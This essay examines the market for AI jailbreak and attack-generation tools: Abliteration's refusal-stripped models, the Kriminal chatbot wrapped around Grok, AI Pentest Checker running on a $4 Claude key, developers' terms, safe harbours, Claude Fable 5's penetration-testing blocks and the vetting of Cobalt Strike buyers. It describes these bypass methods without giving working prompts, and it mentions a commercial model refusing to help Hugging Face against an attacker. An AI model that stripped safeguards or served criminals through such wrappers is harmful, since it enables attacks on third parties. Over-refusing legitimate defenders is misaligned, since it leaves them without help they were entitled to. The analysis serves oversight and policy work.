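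Another objection is that no independent party logs how these tools are used. Jailbreaker stores its prompts and results in a database on the user's machine, so a suspect would control the evidence. When the target is a commercial model, its developer can still log the attacks and close the account, whichever tool the attacker used. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, there might be no outside record of the attack, but they could also remove the model's refusals without a jailbreak tool.

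Makers also can't recall a tool once people have downloaded it. Metasploit, a free tool for breaking into computer networks, has posed the same problem for far longer. Attack generators may lose their value faster than Metasploit does, because developers train new models to resist known jailbreaks. But companies keep using old models, and an open-source licence allows anybody to update an abandoned tool. Makers therefore have to address any worries about a technique before they release it. SpecterOps plans to add new techniques to Jailbreaker only once they have been "appropriately reviewed", but Gupta doesn't explain what the review involves or why a technique would fail it.

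### A model developer that tests its rivals

Promptfoo can compare models from different developers side by side, and it lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. The purchase gave OpenAI ownership of a tool that businesses may use to choose between its models and its competitors'. OpenAI would benefit if Promptfoo's attacks worked better on rival models or if the judge scored OpenAI's answers more leniently. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting a wide range of models, but Promptfoo could support every model and still test some harder than others.

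The owner also has less reason to publish bad news about itself. Promptfoo ran its unflattering test of GPT-5.2 before the purchase, and a similar result today would embarrass its parent company.

The data could also be valuable to OpenAI. When the company's servers judge a test, they receive the attack and the target's answer, even if the target is a competitor's model. OpenAI might therefore learn about a weakness in Claude before Anthropic does. The new ownership creates this risk, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has misused any data or biased any test.

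Users can guard against some of this by choosing another company's model as the judge, and Promptfoo's instructions use a Claude model as an example. They can also read the public code, but they can't inspect the hosted models that write many of the attacks. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that businesses with several AI suppliers often want a tester with no apparent reason to favour one of them.

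PyRIT isn't fully neutral either, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. A business comparing suppliers would do better to run attacks from at least two tools with different owners, use the same judge for every model, and have a person check a sample of the verdicts.

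## Abliteration AI, Kriminal and AI Pentest Checker: sale with little or no vetting

A free attack generator still needs a language model that will write attacks, and commercial models often refuse. Abliteration AI, a California company, rents out models it has altered to refuse less and advertises them for red teaming. Kriminal is a chatbot subscription marketed to criminals. In June 2026, a member of a Russian-language cybercrime forum launched AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for weaknesses.

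Only Abliteration sells anything close to an attack generator. According to the security firms that investigated Kriminal and AI Pentest Checker, the operators of both had already jailbroken commercial models, so customers could use those models without jailbreaking anything themselves.

### What Abliteration recommends and what it requires

*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) described Abliteration as a Palo Alto start-up, then about a year old, promising AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released that month. Abliteration edited GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals and says the edited model kept its reasoning and programming abilities, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (SUN MEDIA, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of foreign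 reports.

GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in tests Anthropic published in September, the model built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. Abliteration's customers avoid that cost and don't need the hardware to run the model.

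Abliteration charges about $5 per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. Ten dollars buys about 4,000 short exchanges, and an account can make 120 requests a minute, so a customer could use them all in a little over half an hour. In October the company launched a cheaper version, days after researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*).

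In *Red-team AI without provider-side refusals*, Abliteration offers to write jailbreaks and prompt injections that companies can test on their own systems. It argues that commercial models change every few weeks, so a team that uses them to write attacks can't tell whether a higher success rate comes from a weaker target or from different attacks. This is a real problem, but saving the old attacks and running them again would solve most of it. Abliteration also claims that its model shows testers how a base model behaves without safeguards. But its model is an altered version of GLM, so a bank whose chatbot runs on Claude would learn very little about Claude from it.

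Defenders sometimes need a model that refuses less. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to respond to an attacker after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). That is a good reason to give defenders access to such models, but not to sell access without checking who the buyers are.

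Abliteration seems to recognise the problem. It writes in *AI red teaming with governed models* that approved users should generate attacks under a policy, and that the workflow "should require scope, logging, review, and reason codes". The company offers versions of all four through *Policy Gateway*, a paid add-on that checks requests before they reach the model. But according to *Policy endpoints*, every account can also use a second route to the model that doesn't require the add-on.

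Even customers who pay for Policy Gateway write their own rules. They can set the scope by listing words that a message must or must not contain. A sample policy in *LLMs for Security Teams* accepts terms such as "security audit" and "red team exercise", but a user can type "security audit" even if nobody ordered one. The gateway sends selected requests to an email or web address for review, so the customer will normally have picked the reviewer. Its reason codes, such as ALLOW and REFUSE, record what the gateway did with a request but not why the user wanted the attack.

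Customers can also run the gateway in a mode that logs requests without ever blocking them. Another setting temporarily stops a policy from blocking requests if refusals suddenly increase. This probably exists so that a badly written rule doesn't break an honest customer's product, but attempted misuse would also cause such an increase. Policy Gateway is a reasonable way for a security firm to supervise its own analysts, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a customer who wants to attack them.

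Abliteration's actual requirements are much lighter. *LLMs for Security Teams* requires customers to have "explicit written authorization for any target systems", which is clearer than anything in Gray Swan's public terms, but it doesn't mention any check of that authorisation. According to the technical documentation, *abliteration.ai API*, anyone can send one free request per device without an account. Further requests require an account, but the documentation describes no check of identity or purpose. Abliteration even invites people to open a free account and "run the prompts that are failing elsewhere" (*Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*). That offer would suit a frustrated security team, but also someone whom another company had refused for good reason.

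Abliteration can't easily check targets, because its model only writes the attacks and the customer's software delivers them. So it can't copy Microsoft's hosted agent, which works only on systems in Microsoft's cloud. Abliteration could still check its customers, but it leaves most of the responsibility with them. In *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls*, it writes that the customer's application "still owns legal, safety, and policy controls".

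### An abuse investigation without the text

Abliteration says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts, but it keeps little data that would help it investigate. According to *Data Handling*, it stores token counts, times, error codes and billing details, but by default it doesn't store what customers write or what the model answers. Policy Gateway adds a record of each decision, but not the text. Abliteration notes in *Zero data retention vs no training vs ephemeral processing* that other providers may keep data to detect abuse.

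Suppose Anthropic found a new jailbreak and asked Abliteration whether one of its customers had generated it. Abliteration could identify the accounts active on a given day and look up paying customers' Stripe payments, but it couldn't tell whether any customer had received the jailbreak, or which one.

The company could screen requests as they pass through its servers and keep only the warnings. Policy Gateway already sorts some messages into categories of harm, so the technology exists. Abliteration says its models won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to SUN MEDIA, so it accepts some limits. Yet its red-teaming page offers test prompts on subjects that include self-harm.

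### Kriminal's rented models

Kriminal advertises on a cybercrime network, but its website is on the ordinary web, where Google indexes it. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* lists a free tier and four paid ones, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Customers pay in cryptocurrency through a processor that doesn't check their identity. The most expensive tier includes four specialised AI agents. ThreatDown interprets one as a tool for identity fraud and another as a tool for money laundering, although Kriminal describes them more vaguely.

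ThreatDown, the business security arm of the software company Malwarebytes, concluded in August 2026 that Kriminal was a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, although Kriminal told customers it was not. The code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor contained the names of its suppliers and links to the pages where its operators top up their accounts. It listed xAI's model Grok as the main engine for all chats. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, supplied models from Mistral and Meta. Kriminal also offered Claude for long documents, but ThreatDown couldn't tell how it obtained access.

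The code is fairly strong evidence that Kriminal's operators planned to use Grok. It doesn't show how many requests they sent or whether they had bought access from xAI directly. Only xAI's records could settle how much Kriminal used Grok. ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it was, and it answered Grok 4, whereas the code listed versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats such answers as suggestive, not as evidence, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) presents them as independent corroboration.

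Kriminal fits an established business model. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) reports that a user of the crime forum BreachForums posted a similar wrapper around Grok in February 2025. TrendAI's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the criminal market was consolidating around services that jailbreak commercial models, despite recurring claims of independent models. This makes economic sense because a criminal who rents a leading model doesn't have to pay to train or run one.

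### AI Pentest Checker's $4 key

The seller of AI Pentest Checker used the name Trim. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, written for the security company Cato Networks, Maor (2026) reports that Trim first posted a free jailbreaking tutorial to build a reputation on the forum, then returned on 21 June with a product to sell.

Maor dates the tutorial to 13 March, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), which reports on Cato's research, dates it to 31 March. Maor also writes that the product came "nearly three months later", which fits 31 March better. Trim therefore went from tutorial to product in either 82 or 100 days, which is quick either way.

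The product is named after penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, another of Z.ai's open-weight models, with 14 ordinary scanning tools. Trim claimed the product could assess a website and produce a report in under ten minutes. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from it. Neither account gives a price for the finished product or mentions a requirement that users own the websites they scan.

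Trim paid a reseller on Telegram, a messaging service, $4 for a Claude API key, the secret code that identifies an account to the model's developer. At that price, the key was probably stolen, shared among many buyers or limited to very little use. Neither source shows that the product still used that key in June. The description of the product comes largely from Trim's own posts, and Trim was a seller trying to impress a forum, with good reason to exaggerate.

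Researchers at the security company Sophos found a wider market for such keys, with sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokers and shared accounts (*AI in the underground*). Developers who vet their customers carefully can therefore still end up serving people they have never vetted.

### Who could have stopped each sale

Resold access can involve four parties. A model developer gives a customer an account, and a reseller lets others use it, with or without the developer's permission. The operator of a wrapper adds its own instructions and a website to the model, and the buyer pays the operator for the answers. The developer can see the text of a request but may know only the original account holder. The wrapper's operator deals with the buyer and has little reason to report anything.

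xAI was probably in the best position to act against Kriminal. ThreatDown found that Kriminal added the same block of instructions to every request, so xAI could search its traffic for that block and close the accounts that sent it. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy already allowed it to suspend or terminate accounts that broke its rules. ThreatDown argues that stopping Kriminal would take a dozen separate abuse complaints, because each supplier sees only its own part of the service. That seems too pessimistic about xAI, which doesn't need to see the cryptocurrency payments to recognise misuse of Grok.

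Kriminal's operators could reword the instructions, open new accounts or move to other models through OpenRouter, but closing their accounts would still interrupt the service and slow the operators down. Their host and payment processor could disrupt it further, but someone would need to tell them what the site was selling.

Anthropic could have closed the account behind Trim's key, perhaps after noticing a sudden change in how or where people used it. But a replacement would have cost Trim only about $4. Finding out how the reseller got the keys could have let Anthropic cut off many buyers at once. Neither step would have removed GLM-5 from the product, and Trim had already explained in a tutorial where to rent a server for $3 an hour and run an altered version of that model.

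Abliteration doesn't depend on a developer's permission in this way. Z.ai can't withdraw the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded, so the decision rests with Abliteration and the companies that provide its servers and process its payments. American authorities could also reach Abliteration more easily than Z.ai. But no federal policy requires AI developers to include particular safeguards, and the government's voluntary safety checks don't cover open models, according to SUN MEDIA. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticised the lack of any regulation of American companies that sell dangerous capabilities. At a White House meeting in late September, technology leaders signed a document calling for AI companies to "self-police" (Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*).

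Closing Abliteration alone would achieve little. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers altered versions of GLM-5.3 from several providers and can automatically switch customers between them. ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. A rule for hosted services would have to cover all the hosts, and buyers with enough computing power could still run a model themselves.

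### How many customers, and how many victims?

The only customer figures for Kriminal come from its own website and could be invented. The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Many users may have tried the free tier and left. At Kriminal's price of ten cents a message, the messages would have been worth about $1,840, although monthly subscriptions could have brought in more. Even if accurate, these figures don't suggest a large business.

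Cato doesn't report how many people took up Trim's 50 free keys. Trim linked to a public gallery of scans, which investigators might have used to identify websites and ask whether their owners had agreed to the scans, but Cato reports no such check. No one has published a count of Abliteration's customers, or of how many of them test systems with permission. The 22 million downloads don't show either number, because one person or automated program can download a model many times for any purpose.

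Nobody has measured how many successful attacks came from these three services. Rapid7, another security company, notes that little has been independently verified about what GhostGPT, a similar criminal product, can do. Even a list of victims wouldn't show how much the services added to attackers' capabilities, because some attackers would have succeeded with an ordinary chatbot or without AI.

Security vendors supplied nearly all the evidence about Kriminal and AI Pentest Checker, and they profit when businesses worry about attacks. ThreatDown, which sells a service that detects and responds to attacks, published its wider cybercrime report with a warning that organisations had about six months to prepare. Its reading of Kriminal's code may still be right, but the incentive is a reason to trust the code more than ThreatDown's description of Kriminal as one of the market's most popular tools.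 The evidence about Abliteration has the opposite bias, since much of it comes from the company's own marketing.

### When both sellers call it testing

The word "testing" does little to distinguish Abliteration from AI Pentest Checker. Sellers of denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline, have also called their business "stress testing". The table compares the sellers' practices, starting with the one least open to misuse.

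| Seller | Advertised to | Permission to attack a target | What the buyer must reveal | Known records | Response to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration AI | Security teams and other businesses | Required in writing, but with no described check | Nothing for one request, then account and payment details | Billing and times of use, but no text by default | Says it investigates and can suspend accounts |
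| AI Pentest Checker | Members of a cybercrime forum | No known requirement | Unknown, though free access was limited to 50 testers | A public gallery of scans | None known |
| Kriminal | Criminals, through a public website | No known requirement | No identity check for cryptocurrency payments | Unknown | None known |

Kriminal is the most open of the three because it courts criminals, lets anybody try it and makes paying customers hard to trace. AI Pentest Checker had a worse audience than Abliteration but, at least at first, was available to fewer people. Abliteration's website names the company that runs it, Social Keyboard, Inc. (*abliterated-model*), so a victim would have someone to complain to or sue, and the company could lose lawful customers if it ignored complaints.

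Abliteration has a much smaller advantage in vetting. A criminal willing to lie about having permission faces almost no obstacle before using the model.

Abliteration could close much of this gap by making some of its recommendations compulsory. It could require identity checks and its own minimum policy for security work, and ask to see the written authorisation that customers are already supposed to have. Professional testers would have little extra work, since they normally have a contract naming the systems to test. Asking for authorisation would help less with customers who ask the model directly for malware or a phishing email, since there may be no target to name. To catch these customers, Abliteration would have to monitor requests and keep enough information to act on what it found.

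## Model developers' terms of service and protection for good-faith testers

xAI could have closed Kriminal's accounts without going to court, because its terms let it drop customers who break its rules. Other model developers have the same power, and they have it over honest testers too. A commercial attack generator can fall foul of it in two ways. The target's developer can forbid the attack, and the developer of the model that writes the attacks can close the account the generator runs on. These are often different companies. Dreadnode's agent can run on Claude, for example, so Anthropic could cut off a Dreadnode customer who was attacking somebody else's model.

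Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to bypass the guardrails of other platforms. Google (2026) bans its users from providing services that encourage others to break its terms, which could apply to a seller that advertises jailbreaks of Gemini. Neither rule helps against a seller that runs its generator on an open-weight model, because there is no account to close, and only the developer of the targeted model can then stop the attack.

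### What three developers forbid

The table compares the current terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on bypassing safeguards. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November, and Google's terms date from 30 July.

| Developer | What it forbids | Exception | What it can do about a breach |
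|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking or prompt injection | "prior authorization from Anthropic" | Warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or end access, on suspicion alone |
| OpenAI | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners | Withdraw access, though users can appeal |
| Google | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" | Google's own "safety and bug testing programs" | Suspend access or delete the account after a material or repeated breach, though users can appeal |

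Anthropic's rule lists instructing the model to produce harmful outputs as a way of bypassing guardrails, so a tester who only typed in forbidden requests to see whether Claude refused them might be in breach. OpenAI's word "unsolicited" is more open to argument, because a company that orders a test of its own chatbot has solicited it, although OpenAI hasn't. OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards would prohibit most such tests anyway. Each of OpenAI's exceptions applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a seller with permission to test for one client may have to ask again for the next.

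Google added its clause on jailbreaking in 2024 (9to5Google, 2024). Its separate *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where the benefit to the public far outweighs the harm. A tester can't count on an exception, because Google decides what qualifies and the policy doesn't explain how to request one.

A single jailbreak attempt probably won't get anyone's Google account deleted. Google explains on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page that it notifies users of confirmed violations and reserves penalties for repeated ones. But an attack generator can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, which looks very much like repeated violation. Many people would also lose their email if Google deleted their account.

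### A bank, a seller and another company's model

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude and hires a seller to attack it. The bank can consent to attacks on the parts it runs itself, such as its filters and the account database that the chatbot can search. Anthropic's rules against computer intrusion allow this because they exempt security testing on systems that the user owns or operates, or that the owner has authorised the user to test. The seller may therefore look for a flaw that lets one customer see another's balance.

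That exception applies only to the rules on computer intrusion. A separate part of the policy covers jailbreaking and requires Anthropic's authorisation. The bank's permission therefore doesn't cover getting Claude to write a phishing email, even if the bank wants to know whether its chatbot would write one.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. A bank needs to know whether an instruction hidden in a document can make its chatbot leak account details. The bank owns the system that would leak, but Anthropic's ban names prompt injection and protects the guardrails in Anthropic's own products. A lawyer could argue for or against applying the ban to this test, so a careful seller would ask Anthropic first.

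The answer would be much the same with an OpenAI model. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI barred business customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", so a bank that had signed it couldn't give a seller permission to do so.

If the attack generator ran on Gemini, Google's terms would apply to the seller's account regardless of what the bank and Anthropic had agreed. The run could therefore need permission from the bank, Anthropic and Google.

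A developer may detect testing even if nobody asks its permission. When automated classifiers flag suspicious activity by a cloud customer, Google may log the customer's prompts and have people review them. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar mix of automated and manual checks for developers who use Gemini directly. Under Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which covers features that Google designates as "Advanced AI", the company keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and can review them for violations. Companies that resell those features must impose equivalent terms on many of their own customers, so a bank that buys through a reseller may still be monitored.

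The seller's attacks on the chatbot would reach the developer through the bank's account. If the developer suspended that account, the chatbot would stop working for real customers. The bank can reduce this risk by running the test through a separate account. It should tell the developer about the account, since Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection. The developer's written permission should name the seller, the accounts, the kinds of attack and the dates. Superagent's customers already need similar permission, because they promise that their tests break no third party's terms.

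Few testers probably write to the model developer first, and it is unlikely that most Promptfoo users contacted OpenAI or Anthropic before testing. Model developers seem to tolerate much routine testing, which also helps their customers build safer products. But a tester can't rely on that tolerance in a dispute. Google, for example, warns users that it keeps its rights even if it doesn't act on a breach immediately.

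### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

A seller of jailbreak tools with a bank as its client has a decent chance of getting an answer from a developer, but academics and journalists who test models uninvited have had less success. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers.

They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The team withheld most of the other cases to protect the people involved, and drew much of its evidence from informal conversations among colleagues. This evidence shows that bans happened, but not how often. The team also noted that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.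 Still, researchers liked testing Meta's Llama models partly because they could run them on their own machines without risking an account ban.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, also a US law, lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Under the proposal, a developer would protect good-faith researchers from such lawsuits by treating their research as authorised, making no claim under the copyright law, and waiving any terms of service that would prohibit the research. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

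Some developers already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and not jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, because a company embarrassed by a finding shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith.

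A developer can't bind prosecutors. Some violations of the copyright law are crimes if they are wilful and for commercial gain, so sellers should worry about prosecution more than universities. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines that research in terms of security flaws, and it isn't clear that a chatbot writing hate speech counts as one.

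**Protection from bans.** A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher whose account has been closed. Under the proposal, developers would therefore also make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and would restore accounts they had closed wrongly. One suggestion was for universities or other trusted organisations to vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The other was for developers to run a transparent appeals process for people they had banned.

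Criminals could also claim to be researchers, so the proposal bases protection on what people did, judged afterwards, rather than on what they call themselves. Someone who used a jailbreak to defraud people would have broken both the law and the rules, and would get no protection. This approach is convincing for lawsuits, because a developer loses little by waiting to see how a tester behaves. It is less convincing for bans, because someone whose account stays open during a review can keep getting harmful answers, and an appeals process can't take back instructions for a chemical weapon. Models are also far more capable than they were in 2024, so leaving the wrong account open could do more damage now. Vetting people before they start is safer than judging them afterwards.

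But vetting costs money, and developers' research access programmes were already leaving some applicants without a reply. Longpre and colleagues expected universities and nonprofits to do the work in exchange for wider participation, and noted that the University of Michigan already played this role for research on Meta's social media data. Those institutions would then bear the cost. A university that is responsible for every misuse of its keys will probably be cautious about whom it approves. Longpre and colleagues also conceded that developers might choose only a few partners or exclude their critics.

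The scheme protects public-interest research and wasn't designed for companies like Gray Swan or Superagent. A private report for a bank may not qualify, and a university has little reason to vouch for a business that sells attacks.

### What developers and others have adopted since

OpenAI was the first to act. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI's usage policies now ban unsolicited safety testing, and it is still unclear whether the policies or the safe harbour would prevail if an academic jailbroke an OpenAI model without asking.

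HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other businesses, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to sue over it. This saves developers from drafting their own text, but it has no effect on those that don't adopt it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar promise for the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree not to take legal action against independent evaluators over their tests or published findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as those on user data and disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The code is voluntary. A seller that attacks a bank's chatbot for a fee is also unlikely to count as an independent evaluator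 of the underlying model.

### Why Claude Fable 5 blocks penetration testing

Safe harbours cover people who attack a model. Developers also have to decide whether to let security professionals use models to attack ordinary computer systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic sorts cyber-related requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories and uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, to decide what to block.

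| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
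| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testing is in the second row because a professional and a criminal may send exactly the same request. A classifier can't reliably determine from the text who is asking or whether the system's owner has agreed, and people can lie about authorisation. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category by default, although it acknowledges that much of it is everyday work for security professionals.

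Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin, which means a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more wrongly blocked requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Such mistakes can hurt defenders. During an attack on Hugging Face, for example, a commercial model refused to help the company. Blocking honest testers may also push some of them towards suppliers with little or no vetting, such as Abliteration. Blocking can still be worthwhile if Fable 5 is much better at hacking than the alternatives, because criminals would lose more by switching. That benefit will shrink as open-weight models catch up.

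The categories apply less clearly to attack generators. Red teaming is on the high-risk list, but Anthropic's examples all concern attacks on conventional systems such as networks, industrial equipment and payment systems. A request to write a jailbreak for another company's chatbot might pass the cyber classifiers but still break Anthropic's rule about other platforms' guardrails.

### Exceptions for verified users

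Developers can avoid some of these mistakes by finding out who their users are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people apply for adjusted safeguards for security work. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and businesses can request access for a whole team. Approved users should face fewer refusals on legitimate security work, but they must still follow OpenAI's usage policies.

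These programmes provide some of the advance vetting that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but the developer does it. This gives the developer more control over a dangerous capability, but it also leaves room for the favouritism the researchers worried about. A developer could turn down a tester who had embarrassed it, and outsiders might never find out why.

A developer can verify a tester's identity from a passport, but that doesn't show that a hospital has agreed to let the tester break into its network. To prevent unauthorized testing, the developer would also have to see a contract or restrict the model to approved addresses, as Microsoft's hosted agent does with systems in its own cloud. A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the resellers who supply people like Trim would presumably charge much more for a key with fewer safeguards.

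Approval for security work does not include permission to jailbreak the model. A verified penetration tester may get Claude's help with an exploit that it would otherwise refuse to write, but still needs Anthropic's prior authorisation to try to defeat the remaining safeguards.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Anthropic has opened an official programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it has proposed a severity scale that rates them partly by capability gain. The programme doesn't cover other kinds of jailbreak or other models. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether taking part counts as prior authorisation. Testers should find out before they start, because anyone who submits a working jailbreak is also providing proof that they bypassed the safeguards.

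Reporting a jailbreak to one company isn't enough when it also works on rivals' models. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is an early attempt to deal with this. The centre, sponsored by a US government agency, passes reports of security flaws to the affected companies and later publishes them. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on many chatbots with almost identical wording. The centre listed eight services as affected by one and seven by the other, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

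The centre notified most of the developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April, then published on 25 April. Most of them therefore had 50 days' notice and X had only 17, whereas researchers often allow 90. The short notice may not have mattered much, since the centre considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own.

CERT Coordination Center reported that various companies had made statements and changed their services, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw. CERT's note lists DeepSeek as unaffected by one of the jailbreaks, even though it also lists DeepSeek's chatbot among the affected services. Six other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had no statement on the page, and Microsoft had no entry, although its Copilot was on both lists of affected services. A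 reader therefore couldn't tell which chatbots were still vulnerable.

A coordinator can tell every affected company about a jailbreak at once, while a programme run by one developer has no duty to tell the others. The coordinator can't make those companies fix anything, and it can't waive their terms of service. Someone who tried the same jailbreak on eight chatbots may have broken eight contracts before reporting it.

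Sellers of attack generators will often find jailbreaks that affect companies other than their client. A bank, for example, may own the findings under its contract with the seller and may not want anyone to know that its chatbot failed. The bank can then add a filter to its own chatbot and leave every other company that uses the model exposed, unless the contract lets the seller report jailbreaks to the model's developer with the bank's name removed.

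## Cobalt Strike and Metasploit: how penetration-testing tools are controlled

Companies have for decades hired penetration testers to break into their networks, and the usual contracts deal with many of the questions that a bank and an AI red team would face. The client first signs a written authorisation, since the tester could otherwise be committing a crime. The person who signs must have the power to authorise testing of those systems. If the client rents its servers, it may need the hosting company's permission too.

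The contract also sets a scope, which lists the addresses and applications the tester may attack and often those that are off limits. The rules of engagement specify the dates and hours of the test, any banned methods (such as knocking a live service offline) and whom to phone if something breaks. They should also state when the tester should stop, for example on finding another company's data or signs of a real intruder.

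Testers keep a record of what they did and when, so if the client's security staff notice a break-in, they can check whether it was part of the test. After the test, the testers write a report that ranks the weaknesses by severity and explains how to reproduce and fix them. They often return to check the fixes.

Contracts bind only the people who sign them, and the software works just as well for anyone else. In response, the maker of one popular tool, Cobalt Strike, vets its buyers, while the maker of another, Metasploit, gives the program away.

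### Who can buy Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike helps testers who are already inside a network imitate skilled intruders. They plant a program called Beacon on a computer and control it from a server, which lets them run commands, copy files and move to other machines. Strategic Cyber LLC launched Cobalt Strike in 2012, and Fortra, then called HelpSystems, bought it in 2020. Fortra acknowledges that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates".

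Fortra screens every order and trial request for Cobalt Strike for signs of deception and considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for it. It also checks foreign buyers against US government lists of prohibited parties, as part of complying with export rules. Fortra deliberately makes the trial version worse at evading defences.

Strategic Cyber LLC said it once refused a Cobalt Strike trial to someone who appeared to be a detective in a small-town police department. The request came from a genuine government email address, and the company didn't doubt the department's identity or location, but it couldn't see why a small police force would need the tool. A few days later, it received an oddly written reply from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". Staff concluded that someone had hacked the department, so they phoned to warn it about its printer.

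An identity check alone would have approved that request, because the police department was real. Asking buyers how they plan to use the tool would be just as helpful to a seller of attack generators, because a company that wants to buy jailbreaks should be able to name the chatbot it plans to test.

MDSec, a British company with a competing product, takes the added precaution of hosting the lab where prospective customers try its software. They first sign a non-disclosure agreement and promise not to copy the product out of the lab. Most also attend a two-hour online demonstration, which makes it harder to buy anonymously.

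Vetting buyers controls only the first sale. Criminals steal older versions of Cobalt Strike, remove the licence checks and share the cracked copies.

### Marked copies and licence files

Fortra gives each Cobalt Strike licence a four-byte customer number. According to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, Cobalt Strike versions since 3.9 copy this number into the attack files they generate. An investigator who finds one of those files on a victim's computer can read the number but can't look up the customer. Fortra normally gives out private customer information only in response to a subpoena, court order or other valid legal process.

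The numbers can help identify cracked copies even without the customer's name. Stevens (2021), in *1768.py Version 0.0.7*, described a month of data from two public feeds that track Cobalt Strike. One number appeared on 18 addresses or hostnames, with 15 different encryption keys. So many separate keys suggest that people were sharing a copy, although one customer might run several servers. Stevens left out numbers that appeared only once, because they could belong to legitimate red teams.

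Criminals can also fake the number. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity*, from the security company Hunt, warned that this was easy to do. A fake number could make an innocent customer look guilty.

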